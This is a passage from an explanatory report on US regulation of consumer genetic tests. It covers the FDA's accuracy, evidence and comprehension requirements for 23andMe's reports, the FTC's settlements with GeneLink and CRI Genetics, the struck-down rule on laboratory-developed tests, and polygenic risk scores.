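For this reason the FDA makes companies calculate and publish the "technical positive predictive value" for each relevant group of customers. The published figures for the 2017 reports are much higher than 20 percent because the chip's error rate is well below 1 percent. Another clotting variant, in the prothrombin gene, appears in about 1 to 3 percent of gene copies among people of European descent, and the FDA's summary lists a predictive value of 98.6 percent or higher for a one-copy result.

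Customers with two copies of APOE ε4, the variant in the Alzheimer's report, face a higher risk than customers with one. In the accuracy study, the chip read one sample out of 127 with a single copy as having two. The 99.2 percent agreement was enough to pass. But among people of European descent, 23.9 percent have one copy and only 1.8 percent have two. If the chip misreads 0.8 percent of the single-copy group, it adds about 0.19 percentage points of false two-copy results to the 1.8 points of true ones, and the predictive value falls to 1.8 / 1.99, or 90.5 percent. Nearly one in ten customers told they have two copies would then have only one. The estimate rests on one misread sample, so the true figure could be well above or below it. The special controls set no minimum predictive value, so a company testing for a rare variant with a true error rate of 1 percent could publish a predictive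 value of 20 percent and still comply.

The way 23andMe chose its samples is a further weakness. In a later application to the FDA, for a report on colorectal cancer risk, the company said it had picked saliva samples from its own stock according to the genotype its chip had already assigned. This method is fairly good at catching false positives, since sequencing shows whether the supposed carriers are carriers, but it is a poor way to find carriers the chip missed. Those carriers would be among the many thousands of customers with negative results, and the study sequenced only a sample of those customers.

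### Linking the variant to the disease

23andMe could rely on existing studies instead of following its customers to see who fell ill. RAPS (2017), the news service of the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society, quoted the FDA as saying that the evidence for the ten links came from published studies comparing people with and without each disease. The special controls require the company to cite the studies behind each risk category and turn their results into a likelihood ratio.

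A likelihood ratio measures how much more common a test result is among people who develop a disease than among people who do not. If 30 percent of the first group have a variant and 10 percent of the second do, the ratio is 3. The FDA's formula combines it with the pretest risk, *p*, which is the risk a person would face without knowing the result. The post-test risk, *R*, is the risk given the result:

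R / (1 − R) = LR × p / (1 − p)

With a pretest risk of 10 percent and a likelihood ratio of 3, the right-hand side is 3 × 0.1 / 0.9, or one third, so *R* is 25 percent. Counting people gives the same answer. Out of 1,000 people, 100 will develop the disease, and 30 of them have the variant. Of the other 900, 90 have it. So 30 of the 120 people with the variant, or a quarter, will become ill. A customer who multiplied 10 percent by 3 would get 30 percent, and with a higher pretest risk that shortcut can give answers above 100 percent.

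The FDA requires, at a minimum, that the lower end of the likelihood ratio's 95 percent confidence interval be above 1. This tests whether a link exists, so even a very weak one can pass if the study is large enough. For example, a company could report a variant with an established ratio of 1.1, which would move a customer's risk from 10 percent to about 10.9 percent. The rule would have removed the markers with no dependable connection to a disease, but it does not require the change in risk to be large enough to matter to anyone.

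Laboratory errors make a weak link between a variant and a disease even less informative. Take a variant with a likelihood ratio of 3 and a test whose positive results are right only 20 percent of the time, as in the earlier example. A customer with a positive result has a 20 percent chance of being a carrier with a 25 percent risk, and an 80 percent chance of being a non-carrier with a risk of about 10 percent. Her overall risk is about 13 percent, only slightly above the 10 percent or so she started with. Geneticists insist on establishing analytical validity first because laboratory errors affect every later step.

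Several of the other conditions address complaints that the GAO made in 2010. "Increased risk" must mean the same thing in every report a company sells. The company must explain which ethnic groups the evidence covers and provide a table of how common the variant is and how much risk it carries in each relevant population. It must also tell customers that another company may test different variants and give them a different result.

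### Telling customers what the result means

Buyers of a consumer test may read the result without professional help, so the FDA also requires companies to show that people understand it. A company must recruit a diverse sample of people who have never used the product and have no training in genetics. It gives them the same kind of short lesson in genetic risk that customers see, then randomly assigns them sample reports and gives them a timed comprehension test. The questions must cover the genetic test's purpose and limitations, the meaning of the result, other factors that affect it, and what to do next. At least 90 percent of answers must be correct for each concept, though the FDA can accept a different standard for some concepts.

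For a life-threatening or severely disabling disease with few treatments, the company must also show a separate page where customers can refuse the result. The page must describe the risk a positive result would imply, summarise professional guidelines on who should have the test, and recommend talking to a professional first.

The company must publish nearly all of this evidence, including the accuracy data, the studies behind the disease link and the comprehension results. Anyone can read it without buying anything, through links on the company's home and ordering pages. Under the FTC's substantiation rule, by contrast, a seller needs evidence but can usually keep it private until the agency asks. Publication lets a geneticist or a competitor find a weak study, although few ordinary buyers are likely to read tables of genotype agreement.

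Under the FDA's 2017 rule, a company may offer health-risk reports to inform lifestyle choices and conversations with a health care professional, but it must state that customers should not use them to make medical decisions. James Evans, one of the GAO's experts, complained in 2010 that the companies' disclaimers contradicted their advertising. The rule makes the disclaimer part of the product's official purpose, and the comprehension study tests whether readers understand it.

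### One review, then many reports

A company whose health-risk system has passed one FDA review, which the regulation calls a "one-time FDA reviewed genetic health risk assessment system", can add further reports of that type without submitting them first. Each new report must still meet the special controls, including the 99 percent rule and the duty to publish. Competitors need their own review, and diagnostic tests do not qualify. The FDA went further with carrier tests and exempted them from premarket notification altogether, subject to some limits.

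The exemption resembles the cheaper process that Jeffrey Shuren described to Congress in 2010, in which a company would have to prove its laboratory method only once. The argument for proving it once is strong for analytical validity. The FDA file on the colorectal cancer report, which did need clearance, shows that the saliva kit, chip, instruments and software were the same as for the BRCA report. Only the variants and the wording were new, so a complete second review of the laboratory would have repeated much of the first.

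The argument is weaker for clinical validity, because each report depends on a new link to a disease. Under Shuren's version, experts convened by the FDA and the National Institutes of Health would have decided which links were sound. Under the exemption, the company makes that judgment from the published literature, and the FDA can object only after the report is on sale. Errors in that judgment are at least visible, because the company must publish the studies it relied on.

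The FDA kept the clearance requirement for cancer reports. FDA's *Classification of the Cancer Predisposition Risk Assessment System* (2025) explains that a result could lead someone to have procedures or treatments that cause injury or death. In 2023 the agency agreed to a compromise on the BRCA report, called a predetermined change control plan. 23andMe submitted its future test protocols and pass marks in advance, and the FDA agreed to let it add, without another review, BRCA variants that met them. For each new variant, the test must agree with sequencing at least 99 percent of the time and give correct readings at least 99 percent of the time at each of two laboratories. The variant must also meet written criteria showing that it is high-risk and linked to hereditary breast and ovarian cancer. The plan therefore sets the standard for clinical validity before the company applies it, which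 the broader exemption does not do. It works because the FDA limited it to two genes that researchers have studied for decades.

### How well customers understand their reports

For the 2017 authorisation, 23andMe tested 694 people and reported overall comprehension above 90 percent. Comprehension was much lower in one scenario, which concerned G6PD deficiency, an enzyme disorder that can cause bouts of anemia. According to Innolitics, readers whose sample report showed one variant scored 73.3 percent. The gene is on the X chromosome, so one copy of the variant generally affects men more than women, which may have confused them. The company said it would rewrite part of the frequently asked questions, and the FDA accepted that remedy.

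Independent researchers had already found a lower figure with a different method. Ostergren (2015), of the University of Michigan, reported that customers answered 79.1 percent of questions correctly on average. According to the university's *Consumers of commercial genetic tests understand more than many believe*, the team showed 1,030 customers of two testing companies four hypothetical scenarios, with sample reports on the risk of Alzheimer's disease and type 2 diabetes, carrier status, and response to a statin, a cholesterol drug. Scores were highest, from 81.1 to 97.4 percent, for the statin result and a summary of carrier results.

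The researchers called 79 percent high, and it is evidence against the view that lay people cannot understand genetic results, but it falls short of the 90 percent standard the FDA later set. The two figures are hard to compare. Ostergren's participants had chosen to buy a genetic test, so they were probably more interested than the average person, while 23andMe's had first gone through its lesson and read reports written to meet the FDA's requirements. The gap could exist because the lesson and clearer reports worked, because the company asked easier questions, or both. Neither study followed people after they received real results of their own. A person can correctly answer that a test does not diagnose cancer and still skip a mammogram after a reassuring result.

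The FDA has been less strict about comprehension for the BRCA report, where a misunderstanding could do the most damage. According to Innolitics, nobody ran a comprehension study specific to that report in 2018, and the FDA relied on the studies from 2017. 23andMe again did no dedicated study when it applied to expand the report from three variants to 44, which the FDA allowed in 2023. It submitted customer service records and complaints instead. Fewer than 0.1 percent of customers who viewed each cancer report contacted the company with a question or complaint about its meaning, there were no adverse events, and only two complaints about comprehension needed correction.

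The FDA's reviewers judged these data "not conclusive" because confused customers might have asked their doctor instead of complaining, and customers who had misunderstood without realising it would have had no reason to complain. The reviewers were right, and their second point is the more serious one because it covers customers who were falsely reassured. They cleared the report anyway on the ground that its warnings were adequate, although the purpose of a comprehension study is to test whether people understand the warnings.

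In presentation slides, 23andMe (2022) described "robust" comprehension studies behind each FDA authorisation, citing BRCA as one example, and said the company had consistently exceeded 90 percent for each concept. That is accurate if it refers to the general studies from 2017. The 73.3 percent score is also compatible with this claim, since a concept's average across all the reports can exceed 90 percent even when one report scores much lower. For the colorectal cancer report, Innolitics lists average scores of 90.7 to 96.1 percent for the key concepts.

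### The BRCA report and false reassurance

Only some of the concerns in the warning letter apply to the BRCA report, namely those about negative results. In the 2018 accuracy study, its positive results agreed 100 percent with sequencing for the variants tested. A woman with a harmful BRCA variant has a 45 to 85 percent chance of developing breast cancer, compared with 12.9 percent for women in general, so a correct positive result is important.

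When the FDA authorised the report, agency official Donald St. Pierre said the test had "a lot of caveats". He pointed out in RAPS's *23andMe scores FDA nod for first DTC genetic test* that it detected three of the more than 1,000 variants then known and would miss most of the BRCA mutations that raise a person's risk. Critics feared that a woman who read that no variants had been found would conclude that she did not have "the breast cancer gene". A year later, *23andMe Health Report Concerns Linger Amid* (2019) noted that public health concerns about the company remained, just as it seemed ready to release new reports faster.

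Anne Wojcicki, the chief executive, argued that customers should have direct and affordable access to information that could save their lives. In *FDA approves first direct to consumer test for breast cancer risk*, from the San Francisco public broadcaster KQED, she said the report was especially valuable to people who did not know they had Ashkenazi Jewish ancestry. She agreed that it did not cover every variant and told customers to keep up their recommended screening. Her point about ancestry is a good one, because someone who does not know of a family connection has little reason to ask a doctor for a BRCA test and may not otherwise learn of a serious risk.

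The larger 2023 version of the report illustrates the critics' case. Its 44 variants account for more than 90 percent of harmful BRCA variants in people of Ashkenazi Jewish descent, but only about 30 to 40 percent in people of European, African American or Hispanic descent and about 5 to 25 percent in people of East Asian descent. The FDA estimates that between 1 in 300 and 1 in 800 people in the general population have a harmful BRCA variant. If the figure is 1 in 400 for women and the report detects 35 percent of those variants, then among 40,000 women, 100 have a harmful variant, and the report finds 35 and misses 65. The other 39,965 women, including those 65, get a negative result, which lowers their chance of having a harmful variant from 1 in 400 to about 1 in 615.

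For most women this hardly matters, because their risk was small to begin with. It matters more for a woman whose mother and aunt had ovarian cancer. If her family history gives her a 10 percent chance of having a harmful variant, a negative result with a likelihood ratio of 0.65 still leaves her with an almost 7 percent chance, by the same formula. She needs a clinical test that reads the whole of both genes, but she is also the person most likely to feel relieved by a negative result from a cheap test that doesn't read them in full.

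The conditions for cancer reports, which the FDA wrote for 23andMe in 2018, require a company to disclose in lay terms what share of the harmful variants its test detects in a specific population. Before customers see a result, the company must explain what it means if the test finds no variants. It must also tell them to confirm any result in a clinical setting before taking medical action. A comprehension study of the BRCA report could have helped to show how much these warnings achieve.

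The controls do not cover the rest of the data. 23andMe's chip reads more than 500,000 positions, and the FDA has reviewed its accuracy at only a tiny fraction of them, but customers could still download all their raw readings and take them to other websites for interpretation. *False-positive results released by direct-to-consumer genetic tests* (Tandy-Connor et al., 2018) covers 49 patients whose doctors had sent samples to Ambry Genetics, a clinical laboratory, to check variants found in consumers' raw data. Ambry could not confirm 40 percent of the variants. It also classified as harmless some variants that consumer companies or interpretation websites had labelled as raising risk.

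The 40 percent comes from variants that people had sent for confirmation, not from raw data in general. People seek confirmation when they find something alarming, and the alarming variants are mostly rare. For rare variants, a large share of even a very accurate chip's positive results are false, as in the example with 1 carrier in 400. Ambry also sells confirmatory tests, so it had a commercial interest in the finding. But the patients in the study were the people for whom an error would matter most. Under the special controls, a company would have had to check each of those variants against sequencing before reporting it.

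## FTC cases against genetic test sellers: GeneLink and CRI Genetics

The FDA's special controls set evidence requirements for genetic health reports, but not for vitamins blended to match a customer's DNA or for ancestry reports. The FTC has brought cases over both. In 2014 it settled with GeneLink, a Florida-based seller of "genetically customized" supplements, and with GeneLink's former subsidiary, foru International. In 2023 it settled with CRI Genetics, a California company that sold ancestry reports.

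### GeneLink's customized supplements

GeneLink and its subsidiary foru, then called GeneWize Life Sciences, sold customized supplements and skin serums through a network of individual affiliates. Customers swabbed their cheeks at home, and the companies sent the swabs to an outside laboratory. According to the FTC's *In the Matter of foru International Corporation* (2014), the companies assessed 12 variants said to affect nutrition and aging, and six said to affect the skin. They recommended nutrients for each variant and blended a supplement or serum to match. Each product cost more than $100 a month. GeneLink announced sales of more than $11 million in the subsidiary's first year, and from 2008 the companies collected genetic information from nearly 30,000 people.

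A brochure advertised "Over 500,000 Possibilities", which is about the number of combinations that 12 variants allow if a person can have zero, one or two copies of each (3¹² = 531,441). According to a pamphlet, the companies chose variants that predicted processes linked to "significant physiological disadvantages", a claim of clinical validity. There also had to be scientific proof that supplements could modify each variant's effects, a claim of clinical utility. The FTC challenged the claim that supplements could make up for what the laboratory found, but did not dispute that the laboratory read the DNA correctly.

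The boldest health claims came from testimonials. In a newsletter for affiliates, a self-described serious diabetic and heart patient reported that his diabetic problem was over after six months on the supplements alone. An affiliate's website listed improvements in "everything from blood pressure to eczema to hormonal issues to arthritis". The FTC alleged that, through such stories, the companies implied without a reasonable basis that their products treated diabetes, heart disease, arthritis and insomnia.

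The companies cited an eight-week trial of the skin serum. Participants were randomly assigned the customized serum or a placebo and did not know which they had received. Of those who used the serum, 62 percent reported a substantial reduction in the appearance of wrinkles after 14 days, and 70 percent reported a reduction after 56 days. The passage the FTC quoted included no figures for the placebo group. Without them, the percentages are weak evidence that the serum worked, since people who expect a cream to work often report that it did. The FTC alleged that the benefits were not scientifically proven.

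Clearly better results than the placebo could have shown that the ingredients helped the skin, but not that matching them to a customer's genes, the main selling point, worked better than putting the same ingredients in an ordinary serum. To test the value of the DNA assessment, researchers would have had to compare customized and uncustomized versions.

### When the order demanded two trials

The FTC's settlement with foru, set out in its *Decision and Order*, requires different standards of proof for different claims. GeneLink accepted the same main terms.

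| Future claim | Evidence the company must hold first |
|---|---|
| A customized product treats, prevents or reduces the risk of a disease | At least two randomized, double-blind, placebo-controlled human trials, by researchers working independently of each other |
| It does so for people with a particular genetic variant | The same, with participants who have that variant |
| Any other claim about the health benefits, performance or efficacy of a product or a genetic test | Scientific evidence sufficient by the standards generally accepted in the relevant field |

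The two-trial rule therefore applied to the supplements and serums, while claims about what a genetic test could detect fell under the more flexible standard. The rule on variants also did not require the company to check whether a supplement worked better in people with a variant than in everyone else. A supplement could meet the rule by beating a placebo in two trials on people with the variant, even if it worked just as well in everyone else and the DNA test added nothing.

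Maureen Ohlhausen was the only one of four commissioners to vote against the proposed settlement in January 2014. She did not dispute that the companies had broken the law. NutraIngredients-USA's *Marketers of genetically customized nutritional supplements agree to settle with FTC* reports that she called requiring two trials an "unduly high standard" for all disease-related claims and warned that the cost could keep useful information from consumers. She also feared that other advertisers would read the order as a general rule.

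In *Statement of Chairwoman Edith Ramirez and Commissioner Julie Brill* (2014), the two commissioners answered that the number of trials was part of the remedy, not the test for whether the companies had violated the law. The companies lacked even one valid randomized trial, so the agency did not have to decide how many they had needed. For the future, the commissioners wanted two trials because replication guards against bias and chance. At the usual threshold for statistical significance, a worthless product will appear to make a difference in about one trial in 20, but in both of two independent trials only about once in 400 (0.05 × 0.05). They also argued that a fixed number would prevent later disputes over what counted as enough.

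The Council for Responsible Nutrition, a supplement industry group, objected to the two-trial standard. According to NutraIngredients-USA's *CRN objects to 2 clinical trials standard in comments on FTC consent decree* (2014), it argued that drugs need randomized trials because they can be toxic, but that supplements with a history of safe use do not. This objection misses the harm the FTC was worried about. Ramirez and Brill pointed out that a diabetic who trusts a harmless but useless supplement may neglect diet or proven treatment while paying over $100 a month for the supplement. They also gave an example of how weaker evidence can mislead. Laboratory and population studies had suggested that vitamin E and selenium might reduce prostate cancer, but a trial of more than 35,000 men contradicted them, and a follow-up found more prostate cancer among those who took vitamin E.

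The two-trial rule was in one respect looser than FTC orders from the preceding years, which had required FDA approval for future disease claims, according to Kelley Drye's *FTC Announces Settlement with Makers of “Genetically Customized” Dietary Supplements*. In 2015, the appeals court in *POM Wonderful* moved further in Ohlhausen's direction by reducing a two-trial requirement to one. GeneLink's disease claims would have failed that standard too, since the court still required one trial.

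A 2015 case against Bayer supports Ramirez and Brill's point about disputes. The government argued in federal court that Bayer had broken an earlier order, which required only "competent and reliable scientific evidence", by advertising that a probiotic helped against occasional constipation and bloating. Experts for the two sides disagreed about what that phrase required, and the government lost. Keller and Heckman's *FTC's Clinical Trial Requirement Threatens Food Claim Rules* lists this among several cases in which courts rejected the FTC's demand for randomized trials. Flexible wording lets a company use whatever evidence suits its claim, but it leaves the agency to prove in each court dispute what the wording requires.

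The rest of the foru order dealt largely with affiliates and data security. Every month, the company had to check the websites of its 50 highest-earning affiliates and a random sample of 50 others, and it had to drop any affiliate who knowingly made forbidden claims. The order runs until at least 8 May 2034. It includes no admission of wrongdoing and required no payment. The company could face civil penalties, at the time up to $16,000 per violation, only if it later breached the order.

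### CRI Genetics and the 99.9 percent claim

CRI Genetics began selling DNA kits online in 2017, in packages costing $99 to $199. The basic package had three ancestry reports, including a timeline that the company said reached back more than 50 generations. A more expensive package added reports on traits such as lactose intolerance. The FTC and California's attorney general sued the company on 20 November 2023. The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Relief* (2023) sets out the advertising claims and the two agencies' objections.

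| What CRI advertised | The agencies' objection |
|---|---|
| Ancestry estimates with "accuracy greater than 99.9%", or elsewhere "90%+" | Accuracy varies with the customer's ancestry and the company's data, and most estimates are not nearly as accurate as 90 percent |
| Exactly where a customer's ancestors came from and when they arrived, over 50 or more generations | People have migrated widely, and the same variants occur in more than one region |
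| The most accurate and detailed ancestry tests on the market | Competitors keep their data and error rates secret, so CRI had no basis for the comparison |
| A "patented" DNA algorithm | CRI never obtained a patent for it |

The 99.9 percent figure might be defensible as a statement of analytical validity. The FTC accepted that accredited laboratories use similar methods and will generally find the same variants in a person's DNA. But CRI applied the figure to its ancestry estimates, which also depend on comparing the customer's variants with those of a reference panel, a collection of DNA from people whose family origins are known. Software then calculates which regions the customer's ancestors most probably came from.

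Suppose 30 percent of the people from region A in a company's reference panel carry a variant, compared with 10 percent of those from region B. If the software starts by treating the two regions as equally probable, it will give a customer with the variant a 75 percent chance of ancestry from region A (30 / 40). A competitor whose panel shows 20 percent and 10 percent will calculate 67 percent (20 / 30), even though both companies have read the customer's DNA correctly. Real software combines many variants, which reduces the uncertainty, but the result still depends on whom the company sampled. If the customer's ancestors came from region C and neither panel includes anyone from there, both companies will give the wrong region.

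The promise about 50 generations was even harder to defend. Fifty generations back, a family tree has 2⁵⁰ places, or about 1.1 quadrillion. That is vastly more than the number of people who have ever lived, so the same ancestors must each fill many places. They would not all have arrived in one region at the same time, and the FTC noted that even detailed genealogical research has difficulty placing people so long ago. On its website, CRI compared genealogical testing to weather forecasting, which is a fair comparison for an estimate, but then claimed that its own results were "typically 99.9% accurate".

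The FTC argued less convincingly that CRI could not have had a reasonable basis for claiming superior accuracy because it could not see its competitors' data. A company could get the evidence needed for that claim without seeing the data, by sending DNA from people with well-documented ancestry to every competitor and counting the correct answers, much as the GAO bought tests in 2010. The agencies' allegation that several competitors had much larger and more diverse reference panels than CRI was stronger.

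Most buyers could not run such a test, so they might look for reviews instead. CRI supplied reviews through two websites, Genetics Digest and Buyer Ranking, that posed as independent reviewers. It bought search advertisements that led to these sites when people looked up "DNA testing" or "23andMe". Both sites ranked CRI first, at 4.9 and 4.7 stars out of 5, and repeated its claims about a patented algorithm. The only drawbacks they listed were that its tests were often out of stock and not always available, which falsely suggested high demand. CRI also paid a third party to invent customer endorsements and hired an actor to play "Wayne", a satisfied Native American customer.

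The agencies also alleged deceptive billing. After customers entered their card details, CRI's website offered them extra products on a series of pages, told them that their order was not complete, and promised a final confirmation page that never appeared. CRI redesigned the pages in June 2021, after it learned of the FTC's investigation, and added a trashcan icon beside each item, but clicking the icon did not delete anything.

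### Why the penalty came from California

CRI agreed to pay a $700,000 civil penalty, all of it to California. The FTC had sued under Section 13(b), which since the *AMG* ruling has allowed injunctions but not refunds, and the agency normally cannot get civil penalties for a first deceptive advertisement. California's unfair competition and false advertising laws allow penalties for a first violation. The state asked for up to $2,500 for each violation of each law, and a further $2,500 for violations against senior citizens or disabled people.

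The penalty was only about 1.6 percent of CRI's gross revenue from 2017 to 2021, which was as much as $42.8 million. It equals the maximum penalty for 280 violations, although even at $300 per customer, that revenue would mean more than 140,000 customers. The money went to the state, not to the people who had bought the reports.

CRI did not admit to the violations. It had to notify everyone who had bought a DNA test from it between January 2017 and May 2021, according to Arnold & Porter's *DNA Testing Provider Settles FTC and California Attorney General Deception Claims* (2023). According to the FTC, the settlement bars CRI from misrepresenting its DNA tests and requires it to disclose its connections to reviewers and endorsers and to obtain consent before sharing DNA information. CRI must also delete the data of customers who had received refunds and asked for deletion.

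### The FTC's lessons for AI companies

When the FTC announced the CRI settlement, it linked the case to its May 2023 policy statement on biometric information, or data about people's bodies, which the agency considers to include genetic data. Under the statement, sellers violate the FTC Act if they make unsubstantiated marketing claims about the validity, accuracy or fairness of technologies that use such information. Samuel Levine, who headed the agency's consumer protection bureau, described the case as part of a crackdown on "baseless claims around algorithmic solutions".

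The FTC then published commentary for businesses on the CRI and GeneLink cases and on a privacy case against another DNA-test seller, 1Health/Vitagene. It wrote that it was watching how companies "use – and claim to use – Artificial Intelligence", and that "DNA algorithms are no exception". Its example was CRI's algorithm, which was neither patented nor as accurate as the company had advertised. The agency warned that companies might talk loosely about AI and algorithms to seem technologically sophisticated, and said that sellers should not make claims without a reasonable basis.

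The analogy between DNA tests and AI is close because ancestry software, like many AI detection products, compares a new person's data with labelled examples and reports the most probable label. For both, accuracy depends on how well the examples represent the person, so a single figure can hide large differences between groups. But the commentary is non-binding advice to businesses, and both accuracy cases ended in settlements, so no court decided how a company must test an algorithm before advertising that it is 99.9 percent accurate.

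### What enforcement after sale could reach

The FTC settled with GeneLink years after federal investigators had first looked into similar products. The GAO referred the companies it had investigated to the FDA and the FTC in July 2010. The FTC announced the GeneLink settlement on 7 January 2014 and made the orders final on 8 May, three years and nine months after the referral. It called the case its first law enforcement action against marketers of personalized genomics products. The referral may not have prompted the case, because the GAO had publicly named only four of the companies and GeneLink was not among them. But GAO investigators had bought DNA-based supplements as early as 2006, when one company charged about $1,200 a year, roughly what GeneLink later charged.

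CRI made its accuracy claims for about four years, from 2017 to April 2021, and the agencies did not sue until November 2023. The delay mattered less than the dates suggest because the claims had already stopped. The FTC alleged that CRI had ignored hundreds of complaints and refund requests, and stopped making the claims only when it learned of the investigation. An FTC inquiry can therefore change a company's advertising well before there is an order.

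The FTC could also act on ancestry tests, which the FDA does not review, and on fake reviews and billing pages, which the FDA's special controls for health reports do not address.

However, each settlement binds only the company that signs it. If most ancestry estimates are well below 90 percent accurate, as the agencies alleged, a competitor making CRI's claim would be just as open to legal action, but the FTC would have to investigate and sue it separately. The settlements also make little evidence public. Under its order, foru must keep its studies, including any that contradict its claims, and show them to the FTC on request, but unlike 23andMe it does not have to publish them. No ancestry company has to publish how often it correctly identifies the origins of people whose family history is known.

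## Where device law stops: laboratory tests, polygenic scores and wellness software

The FTC pursued GeneLink and CRI over supplements and ancestry reports, which the FDA does not review before sale. Some products much closer to medicine also go on sale without that review, including hospital laboratory tests that predict how patients will respond to a drug, rankings of a couple's embryos by schizophrenia risk, and wristbands that estimate blood pressure. Whether the FDA examines the evidence before sale depends on who runs the test and how the seller words the claim.

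### Tests that one laboratory makes and runs

A laboratory-developed test is one that a single laboratory designs, makes and uses. Most newborn screening tests and some genomic tests for cancer are of this type. For decades the FDA maintained that these tests were medical devices but chose not to enforce device law against them, a practice lawyers call enforcement discretion. The agency concentrated on test kits that manufacturers sold widely to laboratories or the public. According to the FDA, the policy covers only tests that a health care provider prescribes, so a company selling directly to consumers could not rely on it.

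The FDA still acted when a laboratory's claims worried it. In the autumn of 2018 it issued a safety communication about genetic tests whose sellers claimed, without its approval, to predict a person's response to a specific drug, and warned that clinical evidence might not support such claims. The drug-response reports it authorised for 23andMe at about the same time only told customers about variants that affect how the body processes some drugs, without linking any variant to a particular drug.

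In April 2019 the FDA sent a warning letter to Inova Genomics Laboratory in Virginia, which sold tests it said predicted patients' responses to specific medications. Inova argued that laboratory-developed tests were exempt from device law. The FDA replied that no such exemption existed and that it had only chosen not to enforce the rules.

### The 2024 rule and the Texas ruling

Laboratory tests grew more complex, and the Covid-19 pandemic drew attention to how little the FDA oversaw them. The VALID Act would have created one system for test kits and laboratory tests. The Senate added it to legislation on FDA funding in 2022, but Congress left it out of the final law. The FDA then tried to expand its oversight without new legislation. On 6 May 2024 it added the words "including when the manufacturer of these products is a laboratory" to its definition of diagnostic products, and planned to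 phase in device requirements over about four years.

The American Clinical Laboratory Association, the Association for Molecular Pathology and other plaintiffs sued over the FDA's rule regulating laboratory tests as devices, and a federal district court in Texas struck it down on 31 March 2025. The statute's definition of a device lists instruments, machines, implants and a few other things with a medical purpose, and ends with any "other similar or related article". According to the Congressional Research Service, the FDA argued that a laboratory test is a system made up of such things. The court ruled that every item on the list is a physical object, while a laboratory test is a service that professionals perform on a sample. It read "other similar or related article" as covering only things like those already listed.

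The court also relied on the wider statute, which regulates goods that companies introduce into interstate commerce. It thought calling a laboratory a "manufacturer" stretched the word too far. It added that Congress had passed a separate law for laboratories, under which the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services certify them. When Congress strengthened that law in 1988, its records covered overlap with Medicare and state rules but contained no mention of the FDA. The FDA said it already had authority then and was holding back from using it, but the court took the omission as a sign that Congress expected no role for the agency.

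Laboratory certification covers only analytical validity. If it is the only federal check, as the last argument implies, no federal agency examines clinical validity before a laboratory sells its test. Only Congress can fill that gap if the court interpreted the statute correctly, but its interpretation is at least contestable. When Hank Greely considered the FDA's powers over 23andMe in 2013, he expected the agency to prevail because of the word "article".

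The FDA did not appeal, and in September 2025 it removed the ten words. In the notice, *Medical Devices; Laboratory Developed Tests; Implementation of Vacatur* (2025), the agency estimated that losing the rule would save $1.4 billion a year and forgo $3.7 billion a year in benefits, using a 7 percent discount rate. These were the 2024 estimates with the signs reversed and the dollars updated. They are very uncertain, with forgone benefits ranging from $1.0 billion to $11.8 billion and savings from $0.7 billion to $3.9 billion. Because the ranges overlap, the rule's costs could have exceeded its benefits. The FDA did not quantify any effect on innovation.

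On the court's reading, the FDA's reply to Inova was wrong, and the agency has little basis for sending another letter like it.

The position of consumer tests is less clear. The court described tests that a laboratory performs at the request of an individual physician, and contrasted them with test kits on commercial sale. A company that posts saliva kits to its customers is distributing a physical object, but the court's main point was that a testing service is intangible, which is equally true when a customer orders the test. A company could design and run its whole test in one laboratory, collect saliva in a tube the FDA had already cleared for another firm, and argue that the rest was a service. In *District Court Strikes Down FDA's LDT Rule*, Bradley, Deschauer and Ballingrud (2025) expected challenges to the FDA's regulation of other "services". They saw the ruling as an application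 of *Loper Bright*, the 2024 Supreme Court decision that ended courts' deference to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute.

A company can also avoid the question by requiring a doctor's order, as Pathway and Navigenics did after the FDA's letters of 2010.

### How a polygenic score works

Polygenic risk scores fit poorly into device law even where it applies. Before 2013, 23andMe and its competitors estimated disease risk from a few common variants, and the companies' estimates often conflicted. A polygenic score extends the same method to thousands of variants across the genome.

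Park and Cohen (2024), in *The Regulation of Polygenic Risk Scores*, describe it as a weighted sum. Researchers first run a genome-wide association study, which compares the DNA of very large numbers of people with and without a disease and estimates how strongly each variant goes with it. Those estimates become the weights. A company then counts how many copies of each variant a customer has (zero, one or two), multiplies each count by its weight, and adds up the results:

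S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here *w* is a variant's weight and *x* is the number of copies a person has. Suppose a score uses three variants with weights of 0.10, 0.05 and −0.08. Someone with two copies of the first and one each of the others scores 0.20 + 0.05 − 0.08 = 0.17. This number has no unit and can't be interpreted on its own. To turn it into a risk, the company must compare it with other people's scores and find out how often people with similar scores fell ill.

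Adding up the variants' effects ignores any interaction between them, though geneticists often treat it as a sensible starting point. Laboratories can choose which variants to include and how to correct the weights. Park and Cohen list the lack of consensus on method among the features that distinguish polygenic scores from older genetic tests.

Some studies have found that people with the highest polygenic scores for a common illness such as heart disease face a risk comparable to that from a single powerful mutation. Scores can also be calculated for many diseases at once, decades before any symptoms. Nevertheless, many population geneticists think the scores are not ready for predicting disease.

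### Why accuracy falls across ancestries

They are cautious partly because a score usually works best for people who resemble those in the original study, and association studies have mostly recruited people of European descent.

A variant in a polygenic score is often just a marker, which people tend to inherit together with a nearby variant that affects the disease. How strongly the two are associated depends on a population's history. For example, suppose a harmful variant adds 0.2 to a person's risk score. In one population, 90 percent of the chromosomes with the marker also carry the harmful variant, compared with 10 percent of those without the marker. A study there will give the marker a weight of 0.2 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.16. In a second population the figures are 30 and 20 percent, so the correct weight is 0.2 × (0.3 − 0.2) = 0.02. A company that applies the first weight to a customer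 from the second population overstates the marker's weight eightfold, even if it reads her DNA without error.

Researchers may also miss a harmful variant that is rare among the people in their study, and the score will then omit it even for populations where it is common. A marker can also reflect differences in diet, income or health care that correlate with ancestry within the study but may be absent elsewhere.

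Height is a good test case for polygenic scores because geneticists understand it better than almost any disease. A 2022 study of 5.4 million people by Loïc Yengo and colleagues found variants that accounted for about 40 percent of the variation in height among people of European ancestry, but only about 10 to 20 percent among people of other ancestries.

The GAO found a cruder form of this problem in 2010, when companies had few results for customers who were not of European descent. Companies can now calculate a score for anyone, so these customers may receive a precise-looking number where in 2010 they would have seen that the company had nothing to report.

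### Selling scores for embryos

In fertility treatment, a clinic may create several embryos and send a few cells from each to a laboratory for genetic testing. Parents have long used such tests to avoid serious single-gene disorders. Companies including Orchid and Genomic Prediction now sell polygenic scores for embryos as the next step. On its home page, cited by Park and Cohen, Orchid promised to reduce more risks and called its product "the world's most advanced whole genome screening for embryos". It listed conditions including Alzheimer's disease, schizophrenia, bipolar disorder, prostate cancer and coronary heart disease. Laboratories can also score embryos for height and educational attainment.

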